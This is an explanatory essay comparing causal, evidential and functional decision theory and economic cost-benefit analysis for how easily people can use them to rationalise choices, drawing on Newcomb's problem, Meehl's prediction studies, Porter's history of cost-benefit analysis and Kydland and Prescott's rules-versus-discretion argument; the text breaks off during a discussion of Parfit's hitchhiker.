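# Are causal and economic decision frameworks harder to rationalise with than functional or evidential decision theory?

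## The decision theories and what it means to audit a decision

Decision theory studies how a person should choose among the acts open to her, given her beliefs and aims. Philosophers defend several rival theories, and economists use a version of their own. People use these theories to make decisions and also to excuse decisions they have already made, and some theories may make such excuses easier than others.

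Nora has promised to spend Saturday helping a friend move house. On Thursday someone offers her a ticket for a concert on Saturday afternoon. She wants to go, so she looks for a theory that would permit it. If she thinks about effects, she tells herself that nothing she does on Saturday can alter a past promise, and that her friend can always hire a driver with a van. If she thinks about evidence, she tells herself that people who go to concerts look after themselves, so going would be good news about the year ahead. If she thinks about rules, she tells herself that anyone who reasons as she does would surely want the rule "keep promises, unless a rare chance comes up and the other person can cope".

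The first of these thoughts has a serious precedent in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians held that a past promise has no direct bearing on whether an act is right and matters only through later consequences, such as the distress of the person let down. The philosopher W. D. Ross objected that, on this view, a person ought to break a promise whenever doing so would leave people even slightly happier overall.

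One view is that causal decision theory and ordinary economic analysis would stop Nora from rationalising soonest, because an outsider can check her reasoning. Another is that she should choose a whole policy, a rule that assigns an act to every situation she might face, because that makes it harder to treat Saturday as a special case. A third is that she shouldn't calculate at all, and should go and carry boxes because she promised to. Comparing these views requires some definitions.

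### Reasons found afterwards

Rationalisation means finding reasons for a conclusion or act already settled on from other motives. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, break it into stages. A person favours a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest. She then looks for a justification, and the same motive biases her search and lowers her standards. The reasons she gives leave out the motive. In their example, a newspaper seller mistakenly gives Dana a $20 bill instead of a $1 bill in her change. She decides that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling papers, that last week's papers were wet anyway, and that nearly everybody keeps the extra. If she had watched a stranger pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

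Schwitzgebel and Ellis offer two tests. The first is whether Dana would have kept her conclusion, with other reasons or none, if her reasons had not been available. The second is whether those reasons would still have seemed good enough to her if she had not wanted the money. A yes to the first and a no to the second point towards rationalisation. Schwitzgebel and Ellis treat these answers only as symptoms, because a keen rationaliser sometimes stumbles on a sound argument. A deliberate lie is not rationalisation, since the person must at least half accept her own reasons. There is also nothing wrong with looking for reasons after reaching a view. Someone who reads that an ice-cream trade group has found that ice cream lengthens life by three years has good grounds to expect a flaw in the study, and may go looking for it.

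Motivated reasoning, the wider phenomenon, is reasoning in which a person's wishes steer her search for evidence and the weight she gives it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. Psychologists now mostly keep the term for cases in which the directional goal wins, according to *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025). Self-deception is closely related, but on Alfred Mele's account, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), the self-deceiver ends up with a false belief that her own evidence counts against, whereas a rationaliser's belief can happen to be true.

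Kunda argues that people can't simply believe what they like. They try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They keep an "illusion of objectivity" because they don't notice that they would have recalled different memories and applied different rules if they had wanted a different conclusion. So how well a decision theory resists rationalisation depends on how hard it is to build a respectable-looking case in its terms.

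Knowing more theories probably does not help people avoid rationalising. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine a professional ethicist who wants to steal a library book and can find a passable justification in any of half a dozen ethical theories. They also suspect that questions with straightforward formal solutions leave less room for rationalisation. If they are right, that favours calculation, but only for the formal part of a decision.

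### Three ways to read "if"

All three of the philosophers' theories start from expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes of an act would be, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the idea through a student's bad argument. If he is going to pass the exam, he reasons, then studying is wasted effort, and if he is going to fail, it is wasted effort too, so he may as well not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying changes his chance of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if* he studies and the probability of passing *if* he does not:

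EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an act and *o* a possible outcome. U(o) is the utility of that outcome, a number for how much the agent values it. P is her probability for the outcome if she performs the act, and Σ means she adds up the products of probability and utility over all the outcomes. She picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ in how they interpret the "if" in that probability.

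- Causal decision theory (CDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a), x) × U(o)
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | a, x) × U(o)
- Functional decision theory (FDT): EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(f(x) = a)) × U(o)

The upright bar means "given", and *x* stands for whatever the agent has observed so far.

EDT has the simplest reading of P(o | a, x), as an ordinary conditional probability: the probability of the outcome once she learns that she has done *a*. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, summarise this as choosing the act with the best "news value". But an act can be good news without causing anything good. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the example of a woman who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If all we learn is that she took the $1, we should suspect that she had a reason,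 perhaps a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she took the $1 instead of the $100 as things stand, she would just be $99 poorer.

CDT captures that second thought with Judea Pearl's *do* operator. To work out do(a), the agent imagines that an outside intervention sets her act to *a*. She then updates her beliefs about everything causally downstream of the act and leaves the rest unchanged, ignoring whatever the act would have revealed about its own causes. This requires a causal graph, a map of what causes what, as well as probabilities.

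FDT intervenes on the output of the agent's decision function, *f*, the procedure that takes in her beliefs, aims and observations and returns an act. She supposes that *f*, run on the input *x*, returned *a*, and in her model she changes everything that depends on that output, wherever anyone or anything computes it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence: two systems' outputs vary together because both compute the same function. Two working calculators will agree about 6288 + 1048 even though neither affects the other. If both happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other. FDT therefore also needs a map, which must cover logical connections as well as causal ones. There is dispute over what it means to suppose that a fixed function returned something other than its actual output.

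The FDT formula uses *x* only inside *f*. A follower of FDT asks which output on input *x* would do best, and does not use what she has seen to rule outcomes out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a policy, and most arguments that FDT guards against special pleading depend on that version.

The three rules often agree when given the same numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares show that they coincide whenever the act is correlated with other things only because it causes them. Most shopping decisions are like this. Promises are a borderline case because people usually accept a promise based on a prediction about the person making it.

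### Where the theories part

The standard example of disagreement is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box.

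A follower of EDT reasons that if she takes only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both boxes, the opaque box is 1% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. A follower of CDT assigns a probability *p* to the opaque box already being full, and nothing she does now can change *p*. Her expected payoff is *p* × $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 more if she takes both, whatever *p* is. She takes both, and usually finds the opaque box empty. A follower of FDT treats the predictor's model of her as another place where her decision function runs, so the prediction changes along with her output. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the follower of EDT and takes one box.

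Causal decision theorists know that they tend to leave with $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they usually reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that a sensible person would prepare by becoming disposed to take one box, so that the predictor fills it, even though taking one box is irrational at the time of the choice.

The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same structure but no predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know that they reason in exactly the same way. Followers of CDT defect because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so they end up with $1,000 each. Followers of EDT cooperate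 because cooperating is strong evidence that the twin will too. Followers of FDT also cooperate, because they take the same reasoning to determine both choices.

EDT and FDT lead to the same choices in the cases so far, but to different choices in the smoking lesion problem, which is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. A follower of CDT smokes, because abstaining would not protect her. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion, unlike a predictor, does not compute anything about her decision. On the standard reading, a follower of EDT abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion and will therefore probably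 get the cancer.

Even slight evidence of the lesion is enough for EDT to recommend abstaining. If the probability of having the lesion is higher by *d* for smokers than for abstainers, smoking lowers the agent's estimate of her chance of escaping cancer by 0.98 × *d*. Since she values escaping cancer at a million dollars, that loss outweighs the $1,000 pleasure of smoking once *d* exceeds about 0.001, a tenth of one percentage point. Some evidential theorists reply that the agent can already feel whether she craves a cigarette, so smoking one gives her no further evidence. In that case *d* is zero and she smokes. EDT can therefore recommend either smoking or abstaining, depending on what the agent thinks her act reveals about her.

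| | CDT | EDT (standard reading) | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take the opaque box only | take the opaque box only |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | abstain | smoke |

The "standard economic framework" belongs on the causal side of this table. It has three parts. An individual maximises expected utility, using probabilities that track the effects of her acts. Where several people interact, game theorists look for each person's best response, which is the act that is best for that person given what the others do. Defection is the best response to either choice by the twin, so when both defect, neither could gain by switching alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium. For public decisions, economists use cost-benefit analysis, adding up the monetary value of a proposal's expected gains and losses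 to compare it with alternatives. Blomquist, in *Advice on Guidance*, describes it as a protocol for assessing public policies mainly by their efficiency, and thinks its basic advantage is that decision-makers can see and weigh what would change. How well it achieves this is contested.

Someone can accept one of the three parts without accepting the others. For example, a person could accept CDT and still think that cost-benefit analysts put prices on things that have none. The parts also differ in what they leave on record. An agency's cost-benefit analysis usually comes with a written document, whereas a private person may never write down her causal reasoning.

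### Five checks

A decision is auditable if another person can inspect its inputs, assumptions and steps, recompute it, and compare it with evidence. Five questions bring this down to something usable:

1. Are the inputs written down?
2. Can another person recompute the result from them?
3. How many free inputs are there, that is, quantities or classifications that the theory needs but does not fix?
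4. Can someone compare each of them with evidence?
5. Would an error show afterwards?

Suppose Nora weighs the decision as an economist would. The concert is worth $150 to her. If she drops out, there is an 80% chance that her friend finds a van driver for $120, and a 20% chance that he finds nobody, misses the handover of his flat and loses $600. His expected cost is 0.8 × $120 + 0.2 × $600 = $216, which is more than $150, so she should keep her promise. But she really wants to go, so she decides that a driver must be easier to find than that and changes the 80% to 95%. Any figure above about 94% would bring the expected cost below $150. At 95% it is $144, so she goes.

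When the inputs are written down, a reader can at least see the 95% and question it. An attentive reader may also notice that the friend's disappointment has no line of its own, although a missing number is much harder to spot than a doubtful one.

When she writes them down matters as well. Kunda reviews experiments in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock told people that they would have to justify their judgments to others. In a simulated murder trial, this warning made them lean less on whatever evidence came first, but only if they heard it before they saw the evidence, not afterwards, just before judging. In another study, people who expected to justify themselves judged worse because they gave more weight to irrelevant details. None of these subjects had a reason to want one verdict over another, so the results bear only indirectly on someone with a concert ticket. Still, they suggest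 that before Nora starts filling in the sheet, she should expect her friend to read it.

The second check, recomputing the result, tests only reproducibility. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines this as getting the same result from the original data and code, and distinguishes it from replicability, which means collecting new data and seeing whether the results are consistent. Recomputing catches slips. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Newcomb's problem gives the evidential value of taking one box as $999,000, but 0.99 × $1,000,000 is $990,000, the figure they print correctly two pages later for FDT. The error doesn't change which act comes out ahead. All three theories do well on this check once the inputs are fixed, because only arithmetic remains.

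The theories differ in the inputs they need. EDT needs probabilities and utilities. CDT also needs a causal map, and FDT needs a map that covers logical dependence too. EDT does best on the number of inputs, but that number alone settles little. In the smoking lesion, an error of a fifth of a percentage point in a single input can reverse the answer. The number matters most when combined with the fourth check, because there is less room for wishful thinking in ten inputs that anyone can look up than in one that nobody can.

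MacDermott and colleagues describe how one could gather the evidence for CDT and EDT. For CDT, one could in principle run a randomised trial by finding agents similar enough to oneself who face the same problem, assigning them acts at random, and recording how they fare. The experimenter would have to stand outside the situation, so that no Newcomb-style predictor could foresee the assignment. The data for EDT are easier to get, because one only has to watch similar agents choose and see what happens to them. Both methods require someone to decide which agents count as similar. FDT has no established method of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

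Nora can check some of her claims more easily than others. Her 95% is a claim about van drivers, and she can ring four of them on Thursday evening. Somebody could use a survey to test her evidential thought, that concert-goers have better years, though results for concert-goers in general may be weak evidence about a person who went by breaking a promise. There is no obvious way to check her thought about what everyone who reasons as she does would want.

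Errors are slightly easier to detect afterwards in the causal version. Her friend either finds a driver on Saturday or does not, and that single outcome cannot show whether the chance was 80% or 95%. Comparing a year of such estimates with their outcomes could. Nobody can observe how the same afternoon would have gone had she chosen differently, whichever theory she used.

### Auditable, correct, and fit to follow

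Passing all five checks does not make a decision right. Similarly, the Computing Community Consortium (2019), summarising the National Academies' findings, notes that reproducing a scientific result does not show it to be correct, and that a result nobody can reproduce may still be correct. Nora could write down every figure, get the arithmetic right, and still be wrong to treat her friend's afternoon as something to trade against her own. Her neighbour, who keeps promises without thinking about it, may leave an auditor no reasoning to check and still do the right thing every time.

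An audit doesn't reveal motives either. A person can rationalise with accurate numbers by choosing which ones to collect. Hutmacher and colleagues write that telling whether a measured bias comes from motivated reasoning or something else is one of the field's unsolved problems, and that nobody can identify a biased judgment without some idea of what an unbiased one would look like. An auditor can partly address this problem by adapting Schwitzgebel and Ellis's tests. She can correct one of Nora's figures and see whether Nora changes her mind or looks for another figure. She can also reverse the roles and ask whether Nora would accept the same sum from a friend who had promised to help *her* move.

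All of this treats a decision theory as something people reason with, but many philosophers would say it need not be. They distinguish a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right or rational, from a decision procedure, which is how someone chooses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists offer their principle only as a standard. Similarly, the measure of a good investment is its total return, but the best way to choose one may be to buy an index fund and stop thinking about it. Utilitarians often argue that most people should not calculate utilities before they act, because they are too likely to get the sums wrong. On this view, people can still use the standard to choose and improve their procedures.

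The same holds for the three formulas. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that each can serve as a constraint on an agent's probabilities, as advice about how to picture the results of an act, or as a step-by-step method that a scrupulous person could carry out. An agent who fits any of the formulas perfectly never rationalises, because the formula takes her honest probabilities as given. Real people can rationalise when they supply the inputs. The claim that one theory is harder to abuse than another is therefore about how people apply the theories, and it leaves open which theory is true. Someone could hold that CDT is the correct standard and also that Nora, knowing what she is like about concerts, should follow a flat rule about promises.

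Consequentialists are generally comfortable with that kind of split, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They count it against CDT that an agent who follows it would, given the chance, change herself to stop using it in future Newcomb-like problems.

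## The case for causal and economic frameworks

Few writers have argued in one place that CDT and economics are harder to rationalise with than EDT or FDT. Psychologists who study excuses rarely mention decision theory, economists who write about rules usually have governments in mind, and decision theorists mostly argue about which theory gives the right answers. A defender has to assemble the case from several literatures. At its strongest it runs roughly as follows:

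1. Rationalising takes slack. A person can excuse what she already wants to do only if her method leaves her something to adjust.
2. Other people can test causal claims. They can intervene and see what happens, or compare cases in which someone acted with similar cases in which nobody did.
3. Other people often set economic inputs in advance. Markets set prices, and a finance ministry may set the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts reduce later costs and benefits to get their present value.
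4. Anyone who bends a tested claim or a preset number in her own favour therefore leaves a visible gap between her figure and the usual one.
5. EDT depends on what an act reveals about the person doing it, and FDT on who else runs the same decision function. Nobody publishes standard values for either, and both are hard to test. So a self-serving choice is harder to spot in EDT and FDT than in CDT and economics.

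Most of the first premise comes from Kunda, who argues that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can build a reasonable-looking case for them. Ethical Systems' *Motivated Reasoning* (2020), a page of advice from a business-ethics group, says that motivated reasoning is more likely when rules are vague. It recommends rules so clear that nobody can define the same act in two ways. Nora's rule about keeping promises "unless a rare chance comes up" is not that clear, because she decides what counts as rare.

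Causal decision theorists accept part of the second premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a good decision as one that aims at good outcomes and not just at signs of them. People can find out what an act causes by trying it, as in the randomised trial that MacDermott and colleagues imagine. But the data for EDT are even easier to gather, so testability separates CDT from FDT more clearly than from EDT. A defender of CDT can reply that observing other people is no longer a good guide once someone acts for the sake of the sign, since most concert-goers went because they like music and not to give themselves good news.

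For the third premise, Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, describes how American officials came to impose uniform methods of calculation on agencies whose rivals distrusted them. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, come close to stating the fourth. They want economic policy to follow simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one. None of these writers compares economics with EDT or FDT, so the defender has to supply the last step of the argument.

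### Formulas against experts

The best-known evidence that fixed procedures beat judgment comes from psychology. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared how well trained clinicians and statistical formulas could predict, from the same information, how a person would fare. Examples include whether a prisoner would reoffend if released and whether an applicant would do well at law school.

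The earliest study Meehl found was by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist who worked with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. As Recht (2025) recounts in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Burgess scored each man on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job, giving one point for every factor in the man's favour. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

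The results of Burgess's comparison with two prison psychiatrists were closer than those extremes suggest. His rule, which required at least ten points, was correct for 86% of the men it marked as safe and 51% of those it marked as likely to break parole. The first psychiatrist was correct for 85% and 30%, and the second for 80% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", whereas the rule classified everyone.

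Later studies mostly had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of health and behaviour. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than clinicians, and they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Recht reports that clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6%, and that most of the remaining results were near ties. He also cites a 2006 meta-analysis led by Stefanía Ægisdóttir, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistics, 10% favoured clinicians and the rest were about even.

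Newer evidence from medicine is less one-sided. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies comparing doctors' forecasts with those of statistical models. They looked first at discrimination, the ability to tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones. The usual measure is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a patient who goes on to have the outcome than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 47% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28% favoured the doctors. The reviewers rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias.

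Only four of those studies compared calibration, which is whether things forecast at 20% happen about 20% of the time, and the models did better in those four. That is thin evidence, but calibration is the quality an auditor would care about in Nora's case, because her 95% estimate should have been 80%.

Recht thinks Meehl's result follows almost automatically from how Meehl set up the contest. Both sides have the same fixed data, the question has only a few possible answers, and the judge scores each side by its average over many cases. Suppose 80% of parolees with a particular set of factors stay out of trouble. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the man stays out of trouble, 0 if he doesn't), so a lower score is better. Someone who says 80% every time averages 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Someone who says 70% for some of these men and 90% for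 others, without any real basis for the difference, averages 0.17. To beat the constant 80% forecast, a clinician has to know something that isn't in the data.

Clinicians sometimes notice something relevant that a formula would miss. Meehl's example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this week. Meehl still wanted a count of how often clinicians are right when they claim that a case is an exception. Without one, he asked, "Why should we care whether you think this one is different"? This is the part of his book most relevant to rationalisation. Nora could count how many times in the past year she decided that a particular Saturday was exceptional, and check how those Saturdays went.

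The tally, though, is equally strong evidence against a claim to be an exception whether the claim is made in causal, evidential or functional terms. The rest of this research doesn't favour one decision theory over another either, because it only compares formulas with people's unaided judgment. The clinicians also had no obvious stake in the answers, so the formulas mostly corrected inconsistency and poor weighting of evidence. The research doesn't directly test what happens when the person filling in the form wants a particular result.

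Meehl's evidence also poses a difficulty for CDT in particular. Recht shows that the best forecast in Meehl's contest depends only on the conditional probability of the outcome given the data, which is the kind of probability EDT uses. Burgess gave a man a point for having held a job, and the point helped predict how he would behave on parole whether or not the job had kept him from crime. A parole board choosing whom to release could rely on that prediction alone, but a board deciding whether to find jobs for prisoners would need to know what effect jobs have, which Burgess's table did not show. So Meehl's evidence favours writing things down and counting, but is at best neutral about whether the numbers should be causal.

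### Numbers for people who distrust each other

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about public policy. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, he defends cost-benefit analysis on psychological grounds, which he thinks are stronger than economists' usual argument that it avoids waste. People judge risks by rough shortcuts, catch alarm from one another, look at cases in isolation and react strongly to whatever frightens them. They often notice the benefits of a measure but overlook its costs. After a bad accident, for example, a town council might ban a product without anyone asking what people will use instead. An analyst who had to list the ban's costs would have to ask that question.

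This is a good reason to make the list but a weaker reason to put a price on every item, since a council that overlooked the substitutes needed only someone to mention them. Most of the errors Sunstein names also don't depend on wanting a particular answer. Nora is thinking about the concert and not about her friend's flat, and a list would help with that. But she also wants to go, and a list she fills in herself does less to stop that from swaying her.

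Porter deals more directly with people who want a particular answer. He thinks people turn to impersonal rules when they do not trust each other's judgment, and he gives income tax as an example. If the tax office asked citizens to contribute their fair share, they would dwell on their hardships and on what they had already done for society. So the office publishes detailed rules, which leave less room for that kind of thinking.

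Something similar happened to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. Early in the twentieth century, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority, according to *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a chapter of Porter's book *Trust in Numbers*. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise it. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business to public dams and canals, sent people to the hearings and made the Corps explain its sampling, its estimates of future freight and the interest rates it had assumed. Porter writes that they won few of these disputes but made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its discretion.

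The dispute over the Kings River in California is more awkward for the defender. The Corps, which was responsible for flood control, and the Bureau of Reclamation, which was responsible for irrigation, both wanted to build the same dam. Under a presidential directive, the job was to go to one or the other depending on whether flood control or irrigation would benefit more. Both agencies did cost-benefit analysis and could show their working, but they measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fighting lasted more than a decade.

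Officials concluded that the agencies needed a single method. The Bureau of the Budget, and later the courts, supervised its drafting, and the agencies increasingly brought in academic economists to apply it. So in Porter's history, calculation restrained an agency when hostile outsiders could question it and somebody else had chosen the method. Neither condition is part of CDT or expected-utility theory. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, points out that engineers practised cost-benefit analysis before economists did, which also suggests that the restraint came more from politics than from economic theory.

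This narrows the argument considerably. The third premise is strong for a government department that must use a published discount rate and whose rivals can question its analysis. It is much weaker for a person using causal reasoning who chooses her own method and has nobody to question it.

### Who can read the sheet

A follower of FDT could respond that she can write down her reasoning too. She could list in advance the people whose decisions she thinks are linked to hers, put a number on each link, and invite others to check her calculations. If the evidence only favours explicit methods over unaided judgment, an explicit version of FDT should do as well as an explicit version of CDT.

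Defenders reply that a written calculation is a safeguard only if other people can read it critically, and that far more people can do this for causal and economic reasoning than for functional or evidential decision theory. Porter gives some support for this, writing that even accounting rules are never self-enforcing and that it normally takes other experts to notice when someone has broken them. Economics has many such experts, who have learned the same techniques and worked through the same textbook cases. Even someone who took one economics course years ago can ask why the analyst chose that interest rate, or what would have happened without the project. Ethical Systems similarly recommends relying on generally accepted standards wherever possible.

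Everyday causal reasoning is even more familiar. Nora's friend needs no training to dispute her claim that he could easily have found a driver. If she told him instead that her choice was the output of a function that many other people also compute, and that the world goes better if that function returns "concert", he would probably feel that something was wrong. He would have trouble saying which step, and might let it go.

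The familiarity of causal and economic frameworks seems to be the best part of their defence, but it depends on current teaching and practice. If universities taught FDT for fifty years, and its users agreed on standard ways to estimate which decisions are linked, much of the advantage might disappear. Familiarity also guards against rationalisation only while reviewers are independent enough to object, and people with the same training can have the same blind spots.

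Training also helps people who want to rationalise. Porter describes tax accountants whose job includes finding loopholes and stretching them. The tax authorities respond with volumes of new regulations, and the accountants then look for loopholes in those. Similarly, an expert in cost-benefit analysis knows which assumptions reviewers tend to check and which they tend to accept without checking. A defender of causal and economic frameworks can fairly reply that these rules are at least written down, so the authorities can see a loophole and close it. Functional and evidential decision theory have no comparable body of rules for deciding whose choices are linked to one's own.

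### Rules, discretion and Newcomb's problem

Kydland and Prescott's case for rules is the most rigorous of these arguments and the hardest to reconcile with CDT. They use "discretion" to mean choosing whatever is best given the current situation. They prove that a government that always chooses this way can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule, even if everybody agrees on its aims and it knows exactly what its actions will do.

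One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose that society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but that once houses are standing it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People can predict that the government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build there, and the Corps of Engineers then builds the dams and levees. If the government had been bound never to protect the plain, and people had known this, they would have built elsewhere. No step in the government's reasoning is biased, and an auditor could recompute every figure in the cost-benefit analysis for the levees and find nothing wrong.

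Patents work the same way. Once someone has invented a drug, the efficient policy is to let anyone make it, but if inventors expect that policy, they have less reason to invent. In both examples, the government's later choice affects what people do earlier because they anticipate it. A government that chooses the best policy for each situation as it arises ignores that effect.

The main example is inflation. Kydland and Prescott assume that unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

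u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*

Here *u* is unemployment, *x* is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation that people expected, u* is the natural rate of unemployment, and λ is a positive number for how strongly surprises matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that u* is 5% and λ is 0.5, and that society's loss is the square of inflation plus sixteen times unemployment. The government can then compare keeping prices stable with allowing 4% inflation:

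| | People expect 0% | People expect 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps inflation at 0% | unemployment 5%, loss 80 | unemployment 7%, loss 112 |
| Government allows 4% inflation | unemployment 3%, loss 64 | unemployment 5%, loss 96 |

With these figures, 4% inflation gives the smallest loss whatever people expect, 16 less than zero inflation would. A government with discretion therefore allows 4%. But people know how the government chooses, so they expect 4%, unemployment stays at 5%, and the loss is 96. If a rule had held inflation at zero and people had believed it, the loss would have been 80.

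This table has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the public's expectation as the prediction. Allowing inflation is like taking both boxes, since it is better whatever was predicted, but those who choose it end up worse off when the prediction is accurate. In *An economic Newcomb problem*, the philosopher John Broome (1989) calls the theory of rational expectations, on which people's forecasts are right on average, a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem.

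The most famous economic argument for rules is an argument against choosing as CDT does once expectations are in place. In a later paper, Kydland and Prescott wrote that their result invalidates the principle of picking the best action given the current situation, and that justifying discretion requires that principle. A finance ministry official who follows CDT applies this principle whenever she treats expectations as already fixed.

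Causal decision theorists answer that if the government chooses a rule before people form their expectations, the rule helps to cause those expectations, so CDT recommends the rule. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the boxes the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an act as conditionally rational if it is rational given the agent's present circumstances, even if she is in those circumstances only because of an earlier mistake. On this view, the government's mistake was failing to bind itself, and inflating afterwards was rational.

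That may well be right as a theory of rationality, but it is less reassuring as protection against excuses, because "given where we are now" is one of the most common ways to begin one. A person who failed to bind herself in time can break her resolution and accurately cite the theory as justification.

Kydland and Prescott's theorem is hard to read as evidence about excuses in either direction. They argue for denying policymakers discretion, but not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds the result surprising because the problem arises even when households are identical and the government is perfectly honest, without the greedy rulers and conflicting interests that citizens have always complained about.

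The practical advice in "Rules Rather than Discretion" does bear on excuses. "Rules Rather than Discretion" recommends rules that people can easily understand, and suggests that Congress could legislate the rules for tax and monetary policy, with a two-year delay before any change takes effect. An official who found a clever reason to inflate could not act on it until long after the temptation had passed. The delay would restrain an official who reasoned by EDT or FDT equally well.

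A causal decision theorist can give Nora the same kind of advice. On Thursday she might offer to collect the van on Friday night and keep the keys, so that staying away on Saturday would leave her friend with no van at all. The consequences of breaking the promise would then be much worse, which matters under CDT. But she has to do this before she talks herself into going to the concert. If she hasn't, then by Saturday morning her friend's reasons for trusting her are in the past, and under CDT only the future effects of staying away matter.

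## The case for choosing policies instead of single acts

Defenders of FDT think that Nora needs a reason to turn up that still holds on Saturday morning, when her friend has already trusted her and nothing forces her to go. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a follower of FDT has one, because she assumes that her decision function, like a sum, always gives the same answer for the same input. When Nora imagines going to the concert, she must therefore imagine that she does so whenever she is in this position, and that anyone who predicted her accurately expected it. A follower of CDT asks what would change if she acted differently just this once, but a follower of FDT does not treat that as an option.

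### A lift out of the desert

The usual illustration is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A woman is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for the woman as losing $1,000,000.

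Suppose she reaches the city. If she follows CDT, she sees that paying costs $1,000 and that nothing she does now can put her back in the desert, so she keeps the money. If she follows EDT, she also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and would learn from paying only that she was $1,000 poorer. But she could have worked this out in the desert, so she could not honestly have promised to pay, and the driver would probably have left her there.

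Counting a free ride as zero, the expected payoffs before the driver makes up her mind are:

- for someone who will pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- for someone who won't: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

These figures assume that the driver also disbelieves 1% of honest passengers. With these stakes, being someone who pays is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

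A follower of FDT asks which output would be best for the input "I am in the city and I owe $1,000". She reasons as if she might still be left in the desert, so she pays.

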